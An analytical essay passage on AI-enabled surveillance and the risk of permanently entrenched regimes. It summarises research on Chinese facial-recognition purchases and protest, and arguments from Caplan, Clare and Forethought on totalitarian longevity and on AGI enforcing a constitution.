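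Local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases by security agencies in the next quarter. Places with more unrest may differ from others in many ways, so Beraja and colleagues also predicted where unrest would occur from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. Weather affects whether people go out to protest but has little to do with police budgets. This method gave a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras and later hired fewer police.

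It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because governments buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest different places had when the weather favoured it, and found less where security agencies had already built up more facial-recognition capacity. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that policing, and not simply a more modern local economy, explains the result.

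The contracts also helped the industry. Two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Caplan expected totalitarian regimes to have trouble innovating, but in this case government spending on repression helped fund innovation. However, China isn't a closed country, and its firms can still learn from foreign ones.

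The study measures unrest through news reports, which Chinese censors can influence, although Beraja and colleagues cite evidence that censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main source of China's stability. If Caplan is right, protest was never the main threat to such regimes, so fewer protests would add little to their lifespan.

### Newer evidence on surveillance

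*Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that monitoring gets people in China to follow everyday rules by making them watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and learn what they can get away with. A government might then have to punish more people, or keep adding new kinds of monitoring, to get the same obedience.

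New monitoring can provoke opposition. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, ran two survey experiments with over 2,000 people on four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places and including smartphone tracking. They theorize that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and on whether they know the state intends it for control. Surveys can't show how many people would act on their objections, and some respondents may have hidden theirs.

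States can also use surveillance on their own staff. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes the work of Han Zhang, who points out that information about citizens doesn't stop a protest unless local police and neighbourhood workers act on it. In the past, rulers could hardly tell whether these people were patrolling and reporting. In Zhang's "two-layer panopticon", digital tools monitor them as well as the public. If this works, officials will find it harder to quietly avoid doing what their leaders want, which has been an important check in many crises.

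Governments are also linking their separate surveillance systems. China's Sharp Eyes programme combines cameras, licence-plate recognition and mapping tools, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). Other autocracies can buy much of this equipment. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary of a recent report that calls China the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology.

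This research covers a few years of ordinary policing and does not measure whether surveillance helps a regime survive a succession, which both Caplan and Clare treat as essential to lasting for centuries.

### Rivals, mistakes and dissent

Clare's estimate for the last step is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan likewise thought it highly implausible that one country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others, because modern communications spread discoveries quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that one regime will rule the world, but it is less reassuring about a regime that stays within its own borders. Nuclear weapons already deter outsiders from overthrowing some dictators, and if defence became much easier than attack, rivals could do little more than set a better example.

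Forethought's essay takes this possibility furthest, arguing that if people settle other star systems and these prove very easy to defend, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. The essay treats this as a fairly near-term concern because it puts the chance that AI will begin to cause explosive technological progress within ten years at over one in three.

Closed regimes also make terrible mistakes. Caplan's examples are Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler, who made his defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. But a totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemy to exploit its mistakes, so it could survive many failures that would destroy a country with rivals. It would still face epidemics, crop failures and accidents with its own technology.

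Forethought expects advanced AI to predict such dangers much better than people can. It also suggests that once people had invented all the major technologies, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order. But better forecasts help only a government that is willing to change its plans. A system built to enforce a fixed doctrine might predict a disaster and still have no authority to prevent it.

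Technology can help dissidents too. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in communist countries to organise and to learn about life abroad. Vitalik Buterin, a technologist, proposes speeding up inventions that protect people more than they help attackers, an approach he calls *defensive accelerationism*. Encryption and tools for spotting false information might qualify. But security software that protects a dissident's phone can also protect the secret police's servers. And photocopiers were useful partly because there was a freer world to read about, which would not exist under a totalitarian world government.

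### Whether a pluralist order could entrench its faults

A democracy could also use any of the methods for preserving a regime's goals. An elected parliament could have an AGI enforce a democratic constitution, which might be an excellent defence against coups. But the AGI would also enforce the constitution's faults. The American constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule until then. If Madison and Hamilton had been able to settle every later dispute about what the document meant, Americans might have found it much harder to extend rights to people its framers had left out.

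Free choices could have a similar effect without any law. Caplan trusts parents more than governments with genetic engineering, because different parents want different things for their children. Leaving the choice to parents would keep a population varied, but its values might still not change over time. Forethought suggests that people may one day choose their children's preferences and make their own beliefs unshakeable. If most people did so, a society could still hold free elections, but hardly anyone would change their mind.

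A permanent democracy might also exclude some of those it governs. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that some future AI systems will deserve moral consideration and that an oppressive state will deny them any rights. An elected government could also deny them rights, as settler democracies denied rights to people who had no vote.

Entrenching only the means of correcting mistakes would be safer. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves most other matters open to change. An AGI with a similarly narrow role could protect elections without deciding what voters should choose. Somebody would still need the power to correct the AGI if it misread its instructions, and a would-be dictator would try to get that power.
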